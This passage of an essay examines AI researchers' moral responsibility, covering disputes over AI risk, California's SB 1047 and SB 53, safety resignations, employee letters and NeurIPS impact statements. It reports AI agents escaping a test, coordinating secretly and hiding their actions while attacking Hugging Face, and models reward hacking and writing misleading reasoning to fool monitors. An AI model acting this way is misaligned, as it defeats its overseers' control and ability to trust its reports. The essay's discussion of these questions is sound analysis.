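The March 2023 letter cited "Stochastic Parrots" to support a pause. Gebru, Bender, Mitchell and their co-author Angelina McMillan-Major replied within days in a statement published by the DAIR Institute (2023), which Gebru had founded. They liked some of the letter's proposals, such as watermarks to identify synthetic media, but said it steered attention towards imaginary "powerful digital minds" and ignored what companies were already doing. The harms they listed were worker exploitation, data theft, a flood of synthetic media and the concentration of power in a few hands. They blamed longtermism, the view that effects on the distant future should weigh heavily in today's decisions, and called it a dangerous ideology. In Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, Mitchell said that ignoring present harms was "a privilege that some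 of us don't have".

The four women also distinguished the duty to make AI safe from the power to set the agenda. They wanted companies to be accountable for what their products do, but they did not want to leave decisions about what to build to tech leaders or to academics who, they wrote, were "largely financially beholden to Silicon Valley".

In May, after Hinton left Google, CNN asked him about Gebru. He said her concerns "aren't as existentially serious" as machines becoming more intelligent than people and taking over, according to Rolling Stone India's *These Women Tried to Warn Us About AI* (2023). Meredith Whittaker, the president of the Signal Foundation, had organised Google staff against a military drone contract and left the company in 2019. Google says she chose to leave, but she says it pushed her out. In Fast Company's *Researcher Meredith Whittaker says AI’s biggest risk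 isn’t ‘consciousness’*, she called Hinton's interviews an "autumn-years redemption tour" and said he had not supported Gebru and Mitchell when they took real risks much earlier in their careers. She took his remark to mean that today's harms were not existential to him, a man with millions of dollars. Women, particularly women of colour, had raised the earliest and most specific concerns, she said, and people had found them easy to ignore.

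Hinton told Rolling Stone India that he never dealt with Gebru at Google, and that he kept quiet about her firing because colleagues he trusted disagreed about it. He still considered replacement by more intelligent machines the greater threat, but added that people urgently needed to confront bias and discrimination.

Whittaker may be right about Hinton's conduct without being right about the risks. AI systems that escaped control and started killing people would kill poor people too, so the danger doesn't concern only the rich. But researchers shouldn't necessarily start with the harm Hinton ranks as worst, because a smaller harm may be certain and much easier to fix. Gebru and Joy Buolamwini had found that face recognition programs misclassified darker-skinned women up to 34.7% of the time and white men 0.8% of the time. A company can act on a finding like that straight away, and nobody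 has a comparable figure for a takeover by machines. Bengio didn't choose between the short-term and long-term dangers, telling the Associated Press in an interview carried by Fortune (2023) that both were very serious.

It is also uncertain how much concern about AI catastrophe displaces concern about immediate harms. Kasirzadeh (2025), in *From Doomsday to Due Diligence*, argues that a focus on extinction sidelines engineers fixing today's brittle systems. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested a version of this idea in survey experiments published in 2025. People who read headlines about AI catastrophe became more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about immediate harms. This is reassuring about the public, but it is weaker evidence about research budgets or a parliament's timetable, where money or time spent on one problem is unavailable for another.

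Part of the quarrel is over the word "safety". Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for more than a decade that AI could cause human extinction, told Albergotti that stopping AI from killing everyone and getting banks' AI to make fair loans are different projects and need different names. Nelson replied that research on safe algorithms had always covered a broad range of harms, and that the British government was narrowing it. Yudkowsky is right that the two projects need different specialists, but even if they had different names, someone would still have to decide how much money each should get.

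### Builders on both sides of a bill

The scientists who built AI disagreed when California's lawmakers considered a bill called SB 1047 in 2024. The bill applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write safety plans, be able to shut the models down, and assess whether the models could cause disasters such as mass deaths or damage of at least $500 million. Hinton and Bengio supported the bill. Yann LeCun opposed it, as did Andrew Ng, who had co-founded Google's main AI laboratory, and Fei-Fei Li, who had supervised Gebru's doctorate and built the collection of labelled images that helped make machine vision work. LeCun and Ng wanted laws to regulate the uses of AI instead of the technology. Li feared that companies would stop releasing the open models on which universities depend.

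The people who understood neural networks best were on both sides, so deferring to them couldn't settle the dispute. Their interests didn't settle it either. LeCun worked for Meta, which opposed the bill, and Li had just founded a company, but Hinton and Bengio had staked their reputations on the danger. Much of the dispute was also about business and law, in which Turing Award winners have no special expertise. It included whether companies would withdraw open models and whether a toolmaker should be held responsible for a criminal's use of the tool.

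Narayanan and Kapoor write that sceptics of catastrophic risk came together as a camp during this debate. They say some opponents were companies protecting themselves, but many of the scholars thought the state was exceeding its authority based on premises they did not share. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that more evidence will reconcile the two camps or that a compromise will work. For example, limiting powerful AI to a few licensed companies might help contain a superintelligence, but it would also concentrate power. They think transparency is an exception because it helps no matter which camp is right.

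California ended up close to that position. The legislature passed SB 1047, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, objecting that it covered only the largest models and might give the public a false sense of security. He asked Li and other experts for advice, and a year later he signed SB 53, which drew on their report. The law requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents to the state, and it protects employees who report dangers. It lets outsiders see more of what the companies do, but still largely leaves the companies to decide what is safe enough.

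### Outsiders' interests and mistakes

Outside experts have their own interests. Reuters reported that the Musk Foundation was a major donor to the Future of Life Institute, which organised the pause letter. Elon Musk started his own AI company the same year the letter came out. Mitchell said that the letter's priorities suited the institute's supporters. University researchers also often need money from companies. One of these researchers, Luke Stark, turned down a $60,000 grant from Google to protest its treatment of Gebru's team. But Simonite notes that governments and charities cannot match what companies spend.

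Outside experts also disagree with each other. Gebru and Yudkowsky both work outside the frontier labs, and they would set almost opposite agendas. Within the AI safety community, members tend to agree, and sociological work suggests one reason. In *Building the Epistemic Community of AI Safety* (2023), Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues examined the community's web forums, careers advice, forecasting and prize competitions, and concluded that recruiting people and producing knowledge had come to reinforce each other. Critics also say the community has been good at placing sympathisers in influential posts. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, Naomi Saphra, who studies the inner workings of AI models, compared academics' distrust of the community to the suspicion people feel towards someone "trying to recruit you to their religion". A closed community can easily miss things,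 but its main warning could still be true.

The academics who kept their distance may have missed more. David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer that until quite recently most of them had written off alignment as "very fringe". In 2023 Whittaker called the takeover scenarios "largely kind of made up" and pointed out that people could still unplug the servers. Three years later OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face, the company Mitchell had joined after Google. NDTV reports that the agents had coordinated secretly and that many had tried to hide what they had done. This was far from a takeover, but AI agents have now acted against their developer's wishes.

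The attack is also a problem for *AI as Normal Technology*. Narayanan and Kapoor had argued that the risks come mainly from deployment, and that organisations would trust AI with important decisions only after it had proved itself on lesser ones. These agents did their damage from inside a developer's own test, so customers' caution offered no protection. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* objects, among other things, to labelling some risks "speculative" and then giving them less priority, and that objection looks right.

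Narayanan and Kapoor clarified their position in a 2026 follow-up, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* They write that attackers, unlike companies, don't have to wait for slow organisational change, and that schools, hospitals and power grids are at real risk. They would rather strengthen those targets than restrict what AI companies release, because open models are only months behind the best ones and restrictions would gain little time. Stronger defences would also help against runaway agents. But the follow-up is mostly about misuse, and better defences at a hospital don't make a developer's tests more secure.

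Some builders were just as dismissive. In 2015 Ng compared worrying about killer AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Since both groups have made bad forecasts, their forecasting is no reason to prefer one over the other, and neither should be able to remove a risk from the agenda alone.

### A say for the people at risk

The claim that people who bear a risk should have a say in it depends less on forecasting skill. A surgeon knows far more about an operation than the patient does but still needs the patient's consent. The DAIR Institute statement applied this idea to immigrants facing automated border controls, artists whose work companies had taken, and workers traumatised by filtering what AI systems produce. According to Rolling Stone India, some of the people in Kenya who sorted horrifying material to train ChatGPT took home as little as $1.32 an hour. The same idea would give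 everyone a say in the risk of losing control of AI, since everyone bears it.

Narayanan and Kapoor hold that a liberal state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They use this principle to argue against strict regulation of AI, but it counts at least as strongly against the companies. A company that thinks its next model might kill a great many people, and trains it anyway because it expects the benefits to justify the risk, imposes that judgement on people who could reasonably reject it.

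But nobody can ask eight billion people for individual consent, and one refusal would stop everything. The public would have to decide collectively, through governments or some other body, and people disagree about whom to trust with that. In his own summary of public opinion, Alex Turner, a safety researcher who resigned from Google DeepMind in 2026, told NDTV that the vast majority of American adults do not want superintelligence and that around 80% want more regulation and audits. A Pew Research Center survey published in 2025 found that about six in ten American adults had little or no confidence in companies to develop AI responsibly, as did more than half of the AI experts surveyed. But about six in ten adults also had little or no confidence that the government would regulate AI effectively.

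Opinion also differs by country and party. In another Pew survey from 2025, nearly nine in ten Indians trusted their own country to regulate AI well, compared with about two in ten Greeks, and American Republicans were more trusting than Democrats. Distrust of the companies is a reason to have others make some of their decisions, but a legislator cannot determine from these figures which decisions those should be or who should make them.

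Smaller groups might be easier to consult. According to an account of the 2023 workshop by the Stanford McCoy Family Center for Ethics in Society, most work on AI safety leaves out community advocacy groups, which may know a good deal about how AI systems affect the people they represent. The participants had not settled what role these groups should play. Rishi Bommasani, a Stanford researcher, suggested that companies would first have to reveal much more about how they develop a model, so that the public could see where it might usefully intervene.

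## The case for refusing or leaving, and what a refusal changes

The public has no established way to decide how much risk from AI it will accept, so the people who build AI still have to decide for themselves whether to continue. Some critics think researchers who consider their work gravely dangerous should stop. Under Douglas's definition, people are reckless if they knowingly expose others to an unreasonable risk, and being paid for the work doesn't make the risk more reasonable.

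A researcher can refuse a single request, as Wiener did in 1947. She can also move from capability research to safety research at the same company, or resign, with or without telling the public why. Most well-known cases in AI are public resignations, but the people who resigned had quite different complaints.

### Why five researchers left

Jan Leike ran OpenAI's Superalignment team with Ilya Sutskever, one of the company's founders. The team's job was to solve alignment before anyone built an uncontrollable AI system, and OpenAI had publicly promised it 20% of the company's computing resources, according to Lawfare. Leike resigned in May 2024. *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024) quotes his complaint that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". He also said his team had been "struggling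 for compute". OpenAI dissolved the team almost as soon as the two men left. Within weeks Leike joined Anthropic to do similar research, so he had no objection to building advanced AI as such.

Daniel Kokotajlo had left OpenAI that spring. He said he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly as it approached human-level AI. He later founded the AI Futures Project, which publishes scenarios of how AI may develop.

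Mrinank Sharma led a safety team at Anthropic until February 2026. In his parting letter he warned that "the world is in peril" and wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it is to let values govern actions. Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) notes that he did not say why he was leaving. Gizmodo quotes him as attributing the peril to "a whole series of interconnected crises", of which AI was only one. His letter is therefore poor evidence about any particular danger at Anthropic. Zoë Hitzig, who resigned from OpenAI the same week, was much more specific. She objected to the company's advertising plans and feared that ChatGPT could manipulate its users.

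Alex Turner left Google DeepMind in July 2026. The company had signed a deal with the Pentagon that permitted "killer drones", according to NDTV's *"AI Could Kill All Humans", Then Why Race To Build It*. His reason, which doesn't depend on believing in superintelligence, is the closest of the five to Wiener's because it concerns what a known customer might do with the technology.

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old mathematician, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 after three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic. *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic* (Revkin, 2026) reprints his posts explaining why. Coxon wrote that many people at OpenAI had not grasped how much was at stake. He thought people at Anthropic had, but they believed no one else would act responsibly, so they had to get there first. He called this "a hubristic gamble that should not be launched from a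 private company's Slack". He argued that anyone who tries to solve alignment in a hurry should first be extraordinarily confident that there is no better way.

Coxon told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead, but that he expected the pressure to race would lead companies to skip steps (*Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, 2026). He did not think current models could cause extinction, and he had joined Anthropic partly because of its reputation for safety. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Exec Admits ‘We Do Not Yet Have A Plan’* reports that he concluded even earnest safety work could not make it responsible for Anthropic to build human-level AI without government intervention or a coordinated slowdown. Leike could address his complaint by moving to a company he trusted more, but Coxon objected to the race itself and left the industry.

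Coxon was also the only one of the five whose job was to make models more capable. He worked on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from huge amounts of text, images and code. According to Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*, a friend had once tried to talk him out of this work because it might be dangerous for the world, but he carried on. The other four all did some form of safety work. The argument for stopping dangerous work applies directly to Coxon's job, whereas a safety researcher who quits may be removing a precaution. Joe Benton avoided this problem when he left Anthropic's safety team in late August 2026 by joining METR, an independent organisation that tests AI systems, where he could keep doing safety research.

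### The people who agreed and stayed

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon about the danger. "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans," he wrote, quoted in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). He put the chance at more than 10% within a decade, though he considered the risk from current models low. He believed Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track to" have one.

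Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team at Anthropic, added that more senior employees were generally more worried, and said he was speaking only for himself. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, reports that Marks said companies keep building anyway because of commercial pressure and the fear that less responsible competitors will get there first.

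Hubinger's figure is a personal judgement about something that has never happened, and The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* points out that many serious researchers put the risk far lower. But his estimate isn't eccentric. In a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers by AI Impacts, a research group, the typical respondent gave a 5% chance that advances in AI would cause human extinction or something similarly bad. The typical answer rose to 10% when the question was specifically about losing control of AI.

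Someone can believe all this and consistently stay, because they may think that companies should not be building these systems but that, as long as they do, somebody competent should work on alignment. Hubinger's own decision should depend on whether his work makes the risk smaller than it would be without him, which it could do even if the total risk is terrible. This defence is harder to make for someone in pretraining, whose work makes the models more capable and can reduce the danger only indirectly, by helping a careful company stay ahead of a careless one.

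Safety researchers who stay also have to consider whether their methods will work. Marks wrote that existing methods can only "nudge AIs towards better behavior". He described the industry's tentative plan as building AI that can align its successors better than people can align today's models. If that plan fails, the safety teams may have made their employers more confident without making the models safe.

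In *Some Anthropic engineers think AI might end us. Why race ahead?*, the columnist Parmy Olson finds the companies' own reasoning circular and asks why AI that rapidly improves itself would make everyone safer just because it was developed first at Anthropic. That is a fair question for Hubinger and Marks too, but they can justify working on alignment without answering it. They need to answer it only if they also defend their employer's decision to race.

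### If somebody else would do the work

Hinton said that somebody else would have done his work if he had not, and called this "the normal excuse". The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined this argument in a 1975 paper, "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It". One of his examples is a scientist who takes a job developing chemical and biological weapons. The scientist admits that it would be better if nobody did the work, but says that if he turns the job down, someone else will do it just as well.

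How much difference one person makes depends partly on how completely the employer can replace her. Suppose a company has $T$ months of work left, at its current pace, before it can build some dangerous system. Some of its staff leave, and after it has hired replacements it has still lost a share $x$ of its pace. The remaining work then takes $T/(1-x)$ months, so the delay is

$$\frac{T}{1-x} - T = \frac{T\,x}{1-x}.$$

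Suppose $T = 24$ and a researcher contributes 0.1% of her company's pace, the average share at a company of a thousand people. If the company can replace 90% of her contribution, it loses 0.01% of its pace, so $x = 0.0001$. Her resignation delays the system by 0.0024 months, or a little under two hours.

Now suppose that 500 such people, who together account for half of the company's pace, leave at the same time, and that the company can replace only 30% of their work. It loses 35% of its pace, so the delay is $24 \times 0.35 / 0.65$, or about 13 months. These numbers are invented, but they show how much the delay depends on replacement. If the company could also replace 90% of the work of these 500, the delay would be only about five and a half weeks.

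Companies would probably find it harder to replace many researchers at once than to replace one, because few people have the skills and those who remain have to spend their time training the newcomers. But companies may soon be able to replace staff with AI. Coxon said in a television interview that it was strange to do so little of the programming himself. If AI takes over more of the research, $x$ will fall, and a walkout next year might cause a shorter delay than one today.

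Competition also limits the effect. If a rival is two months behind, the 13-month delay at one company postpones the dangerous system by two months at most, because the rival will have built it by then. The delay would be even shorter if some of the people who left joined the rival.

The argument that someone else would do the work is easy to confuse with the argument that one person's share is too small to matter. Glover's best-known example is about the second argument. A hundred armed bandits raid a village, and each steals one villager's lunch of a hundred beans. The next week, each bandit takes one bean from every plate. No villager could notice the loss of a single bean, so each bandit can claim he harmed nobody, yet the villagers go just as hungry as before. Glover concluded that we should count a harm in proportion to its size, even when it is too small for any victim to perceive.

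By that reasoning, even a short delay has value. If the system were certain to kill everyone, delaying it by a little under two hours would give eight billion people about 1.6 million more years of life in total. But if the system would cure cancer, the same delay would mean more people died of cancer. A researcher therefore can't use the size of the delay to decide whether to leave unless she also has a view on whether the system will do more harm than good.

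### What the calculation leaves out

Coxon's resignation mattered mainly because people heard about it, but the formula counts only the lost labour. His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to ABC7's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). Glover thought people should count such side effects, including the example a refusal sets for others.

A resignation is also more convincing when the person gives something up. Coxon left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have become his to keep, so he could say that he gained nothing by talking up the company. He did keep his shares in OpenAI. NDTV's *I Like Money, Bro* reports that when the political scientist Rob Reich asked him at a Stanford event in November why he had not given them up, Coxon answered, "I like money, bro," and agreed that it was "blood money". This weakens his moral standing more than his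 evidence. Calling for a possible ban on improving OpenAI's models would be an unlikely way to raise the company's value, though people who think warnings of doom help sell AI shares will not be convinced.

A researcher who leaves also gives up her influence inside the company. If only the worried people resign, the least worried will make the decisions. Leike's departure may have done this kind of harm, since OpenAI no longer had his team afterwards. Coxon told the Stanford audience, "I'm not sure I made the right decision in leaving." He thought he might have had at least as much impact by staying and doing safety research, and he did not rule out going back.

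This is a good argument for staying only if the influence is real. Almost anyone can tell herself that she is a moderating presence, and Bengio has described how readily researchers find arguments for continuing. After two years, someone who stayed to influence the company should be able to name something it did differently because of her, such as a test it ran or a release it delayed, and she should doubt the argument if she can't.

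Finally, some people think taking part in a grave wrong is bad in itself, even if refusing would change nothing. The philosopher Bernard Williams gave an example like Glover's in 1973. George, an unemployed chemist with a family, is offered a job in a laboratory working on chemical and biological weapons, which he opposes. If he refuses, a keener man will take the job and work faster. Williams thought that a theory on which George should simply accept misses the special responsibility people have for what they themselves do. International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits* quotes Coxon giving a similar reason for leaving: "I thought I can't be part of this anymore." The usual historical comparison is Joseph Rotblat, a physicist who left the atomic bomb project in 1944.

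Glover was wary of this kind of principle because people who follow it may keep themselves blameless at the victims' expense. He is right when staying would clearly save lives, but a capability researcher who is easy to replace is rarely in that position. When her departure changes the date by two hours and her presence changes little else, she has little reason to override her wish not to take part. That wish gives a safety researcher less reason to leave, because her work is meant to prevent the wrong.

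### Acting together

Besides appealing to his colleagues to resign, Coxon asked whether they should put their heads down because "it's happening anyway" or "take this moment to call for different conditions". Employees had already called for different conditions twice.

In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees published an open letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Eleven came from OpenAI, including Kokotajlo, and two from Google DeepMind. Six of them withheld their names, among them everyone who still worked at OpenAI. Hinton, Bengio and Russell endorsed the letter. The signatories asked AI companies to:

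- stop forbidding or punishing criticism about risks
- set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent organisation
- support a culture of open criticism
- refrain from retaliating against people who go public with confidential information about risks after other channels have failed

They did not ask the companies to slow down. They wanted to be free to say so if they came to think it necessary.

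The second letter, "Pacing the Frontier", was about the pace of AI development itself and drew far more signatures. More than 1,100 employees of the leading AI companies signed it in July 2026, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026). They wanted Washington to back work with other countries on tools that could "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", as The New Republic's *Anthropic Insiders Casually Admit AI Could "Kill All Humans"* quotes it. They were asking for the means to slow AI research, not for an immediate halt.

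Jasmine Wang, a safety researcher at OpenAI who signed the letter, later counted 1,386 signatories. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, Mowshowitz quotes her rough guess that they made up 8 to 10% of everyone working at frontier labs, which would put the total at around 14,000 to 17,000 people. The 500 people in the example above would be a little over a third of the signatories, so a walkout of that size is at least imaginable. But giving up a job is a much bigger sacrifice than signing a letter, and nobody knows how many signatories would do it.

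Company leaders soon said similar things. Sam Altman said in July that he had spoken to White House officials about the "need" to pace AI development, according to The Business Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026), and Amodei's September essay has almost the same title as the letter. Employees had asked for something that would require their employers to give something up only if rivals did too, so the leaders conceded little by agreeing. The condition probably also helped the letter attract signatures.

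On 24 November, Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that Anthropic and OpenAI both had models far more powerful than any they had released, and that many employees no longer believed these could be released safely. She had spoken to more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates. Some employees thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted companies to stop training new models entirely.

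Her sources gave two main reasons. More capable models are better at reward hacking, which can include getting past safety measures to earn a higher score in training. Researchers have also relied on reading the reasoning a model writes out before it acts, but the sources said the most advanced models sometimes hide that reasoning or write a misleading version to satisfy the people checking. One researcher told Mills that models smarter than people "will in fact be able to trick us successfully".

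Two dozen anonymous sources can't tell us what most employees think, and alarmed employees are more likely to talk to a reporter. Outsiders also can't easily check the claims about hidden reasoning. But the companies did not deny that there was a problem. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic said that the hardest safety work was still ahead and that it might hold back even if doing so hurt the company.

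Mills describes a proposal to keep the most powerful models inside the companies. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and the attack on Hugging Face supports this, because the models responsible had not been released. Such a policy would protect the public from misuse by customers but do little about loss of control. It would also make a walkout over a release largely irrelevant, since the dangerous work would continue in private.

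### What keeps employees quiet

Employees who want to warn the public may have a lot of money to lose. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to promise never to criticise the company, and threatened in its documents to take back shares they had already earned if they refused. Kokotajlo refused to sign, though he thought this would cost him about 85% of his family's wealth. After Kelsey Piper reported on the terms in Vox, Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares. The company released former employees from the promise, and Kokotajlo kept his shares.

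Shares can keep people quiet without any such promise. Anthropic's employees must stay six months before their first shares vest, and reports before its stock market listing suggested the company might be worth as much as $2 trillion. Someone who is about to become rich has a strong reason to wait, and perhaps to decide meanwhile that things are not so bad. Coxon's early exit was unusual, as Axios notes that other researchers who resigned over safety had worked for years first and presumably owned their shares by then.

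Employers can also dismiss people. On 1 October 2026 the *Wall Street Journal* revealed that OpenAI had fired three safety researchers, Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. Common Dreams' *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'* reports that OpenAI accused them of sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. In an open letter, the three said they believed they had really been fired for advocating safety. Mediafax's *Cercetători concediați de OpenAI denunță riscurile legate de inteligența artificială*, a Romanian report, says they maintained that they had acted within their duties and called their dismissal terrible for those who remained. OpenAI denied firing anyone for raising concerns and said there had been a further breach of trust. It also said it agreed with the researchers' recommendation that people should be able to follow how models reason.

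Outsiders can't tell who is right without knowing what the three shared, and with whom. All three had criticised the industry or OpenAI in public while they worked there. Korbak had written that he was very happy to be allowed to say he was "quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI does". OpenAI had tolerated the criticism for some time, which counts a little in its favour. But colleagues who don't know the details may still decide it is safer to say nothing.

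The law offers researchers limited protection. Traditional whistleblower laws mostly cover people who report that an employer has broken the law, and the signatories of the 2024 letter complained that many of the risks they worried about were not yet regulated. A company can train a model that its own staff consider a threat to humanity without committing an offence.

California's SB 53 partly closes this gap. It protects employees of frontier developers who report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no law. The protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, and only reports made to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for such reports.

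A pretraining researcher such as Coxon would probably not qualify, and the law does not protect posts on social media. He rejects the word "whistleblower" anyway, because he revealed no company secrets and only said in public what researchers say in private. The three OpenAI researchers had jobs closer to those the law describes, but it does not protect giving information to an outside safety organisation. A federal bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025 was meant to cover AI workers nationwide who report serious dangers to public safety, even if no one has broken a law. It too focused on reports to the authorities and within the company.

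### Do resignations change what companies do?

Staff pressure has changed a company's conduct before, though not permanently. In 2018 about 4,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, the military drone contract that Meredith Whittaker had organised against, and about a dozen resigned. Google let the contract lapse and promised not to build AI for weapons. It dropped the promise about seven years later, in February 2025, and the following year it signed the deal that Turner left over.

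OpenAI's employees got what they demanded much faster in November 2023. After the board dismissed Altman, more than 700 of the roughly 770 staff threatened to move to Microsoft unless the board reinstated him, and he returned within days. Nearly everyone had signed, Microsoft had offered them all jobs, and the board could meet their demand at once. A tenth of the workforce asking a government for an international effort has none of those advantages.

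OpenAI's retreat over its exit terms in 2024 is the clearest success by people worried about safety. Kokotajlo refused one specific condition, a journalist exposed it, and the company withdrew it. But a company can drop a contract clause more easily than it can delay a product. Leike asked for a bigger concession, and his resignation led immediately to the end of his team.

Coxon's influence is much harder to judge. In the same week, Altman told a company meeting that OpenAI might slow its development, perhaps together with other labs, and Amodei published his call to pace the frontier four days after the resignation. The Hindustan Times traces a "global reckoning" to Coxon, and Amodei said he agreed with him more than he disagreed. But the day before Coxon resigned, OpenAI's chief scientist had called for slowing down, and both companies had already paused some of their work. In his essay,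 Amodei gives the speed of progress and the Hugging Face attack as his reasons. Coxon may have made it easier for the leaders to say publicly what they already thought.

Decisions that a company reversed would be better evidence. Internal records might show, for example, that managers postponed a scheduled release because particular people had resigned or threatened to. Comparing companies that had similar accidents but different numbers of departures would also help. Meta's AI escaped from a test too, but Mark Zuckerberg opposes the slowdown that Altman and Amodei now favour. Resignations at OpenAI and Anthropic may have contributed to this difference, but the three companies differed in many other ways, and some of Meta's employees had also signed the July letter.

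A company's spending would be better evidence of a resignation's effect than its statements. Leike complained about computing power, which a company can count. If OpenAI or Anthropic gave its safety teams a larger share of computing power after a resignation, and didn't cut that share when a rival released a better model, that would be good evidence that the resignation had worked.

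## Can researchers foresee the harms of their work?

Jacob Coxon left Anthropic because of what he expected to happen. Any duty to avoid foreseeable harm depends on such expectations, and it requires little of people who can't predict far ahead. Douglas's argument implies that a researcher is negligent only if she could have foreseen enough to act differently.

Researchers can foresee the kind of harm more easily than its date or size. The developers of GPT-3 expected people to use it for phishing but did not know when they would start. Knowing the kind of harm is enough to justify a safeguard, but not to decide whether withholding a model for nine months would help or whether the harm will outweigh the benefits.

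### What the authors of 1,898 papers predicted

In 2020 the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), one of the largest in machine learning, required every paper to include a statement of its broader impact, covering possible harms as well as benefits. This requirement was new to most authors. In an opinion piece for the Stanford AI Lab, doctoral students complained that nobody had ever told them to discuss such questions openly or given them an incentive to do so.

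*AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine and colleagues, 2021) analysed the statements in all 1,898 accepted papers. The statements averaged 169 words, or about seven sentences. Some authors wrote only "Not applicable", while the developers of GPT-3 wrote 4,337 words. The conference allowed authors to opt out if they foresaw no particular application, and about 10% did so. The share was 25% for theory papers and 2% for applied papers. Authors used words meaning "positive" more often than words meaning "negative", though Ashurst and colleagues call this a crude measure.

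A short impact statement can still name the right danger, but most statements don't discuss when it might arise. For *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements*, Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos (2021) read a random sample of 300 statements. They found that 24% discussed bias or fairness, 19% privacy, 6% work and employment, and 6% effects on the media, especially misinformation. Only 10% mentioned when the consequences might come, and these rarely went beyond calling them immediate or long-term.

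Researchers had not tried very hard when they wrote their broader impact statements. *Like a Researcher Stating Broader Impact For the Very First Time* (Abuhamad and Rheault, 2020) surveyed 50 researchers, 37 of whom had submitted papers. The vast majority of those 37 spent less than two hours on the statement, and 84% wrote it without help from outside the team. "If I liked writing fiction I would be writing novels," one respondent said. The survey was small and people chose whether to answer it, but the length of the statements also suggests that researchers put little effort into them. The statements therefore show what researchers can foresee in an hour or two, which may be much less than they could foresee with more effort.

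In 2020 Jonathan Ho, Ajay Jain and Pieter Abbeel improved diffusion, a method that makes a picture by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. They warned that people could fake pictures of public figures for political purposes, and that better generators might make fakes harder to detect. Stable Diffusion and other popular image generators later used the method. By the spring of 2023, fake photographs of Donald Trump being arrested were spreading online.

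But they did not mention fake sexual images, which people soon made of real women and children. They also listed art among the likely benefits without considering that illustrators might lose work. They could have foreseen the fake sexual images by asking anyone who studied faked videos. In 2019 the company Deeptrace had reported that 96% of the faked videos it found online were pornographic.

### From a statement to a checklist

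NeurIPS replaced the compulsory statement with a checklist after a year. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2021) explained in *Introducing the NeurIPS 2021 Paper Checklist* that authors wanted more guidance on responsible research and more freedom in how they discussed it. The checklist covered many topics, including reproducibility, and had one question about potential harm to society. Authors could answer "no" without risking rejection for it, and the organisers told reviewers to reward candour. However, any discussion of harm now counted towards the page limit, which the organisers raised from eight pages to nine.

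In 2020, about 90% of authors at least attempted to discuss the social impact of their work. *Examining Responsibility and Deliberation in AI Impact Statements and Ethics Reviews* (Liu, Nanayakkara and colleagues, 2022) reports that a search of the 2021 papers found such a discussion in only 32.9% of them.

Liu and colleagues then read 231 of the discussions closely. Of these, 14% mentioned malicious users, often with the same few examples, such as deepfakes, fake news and surveillance. Although the conference had asked about harms, 36% discussed benefits. Only 11% proposed a way to reduce a harm, and just five papers, or 2.2%, reported doing anything about one. The last figure matters most for a duty of care, because foreseeing a harm doesn't protect anyone unless someone acts on it. Some of the other authors may have been unable to do anything useful, but it is hard to believe this of nearly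 all of them.

The checklist is still in use, with much the same rules. In its advice for 2025, NeurIPS told authors that they did not need a separate section on broader impacts but should still consider potential harms. In November 2026, *Bet Imaginatively, not Historically in Independent-Data Sequential Testing* (2026), a paper on statistical tests, answered "No" to the question about impacts, explaining that it briefly mentioned a benefit and did not address any harms. *Where to Approximate in Neurosymbolic Inference?* (2026) answered "N/A" because its research was foundational.

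Both answers may be reasonable, since it is hard to think of a precaution to take with a better statistical test. But the Montreal group could have given the same answers about attention in 2014, and no reader at the time could have known which foundational paper would change the world.

### Asking before the work begins

Nanayakkara and colleagues concluded that most researchers had written their statements near the end of a project, when there was little left to change. One remedy is to ask researchers about possible harms earlier. American universities already have ethics boards that review studies on human subjects before they begin, but under federal rules these boards should not consider the long-range effects of applying the knowledge gained. Elisa Hurley, writing as executive director of PRIM&R, an association for people who oversee research ethics, has asked whether those rules should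 change.

Stanford University worked around the restriction by creating a second board, the Ethics and Society Review. Researchers who apply to a participating grant programme describe the risks their project poses to society and commit to ways of reducing them. A panel of academics from several fields replies, sometimes more than once, and the researchers get no money until they complete the process.

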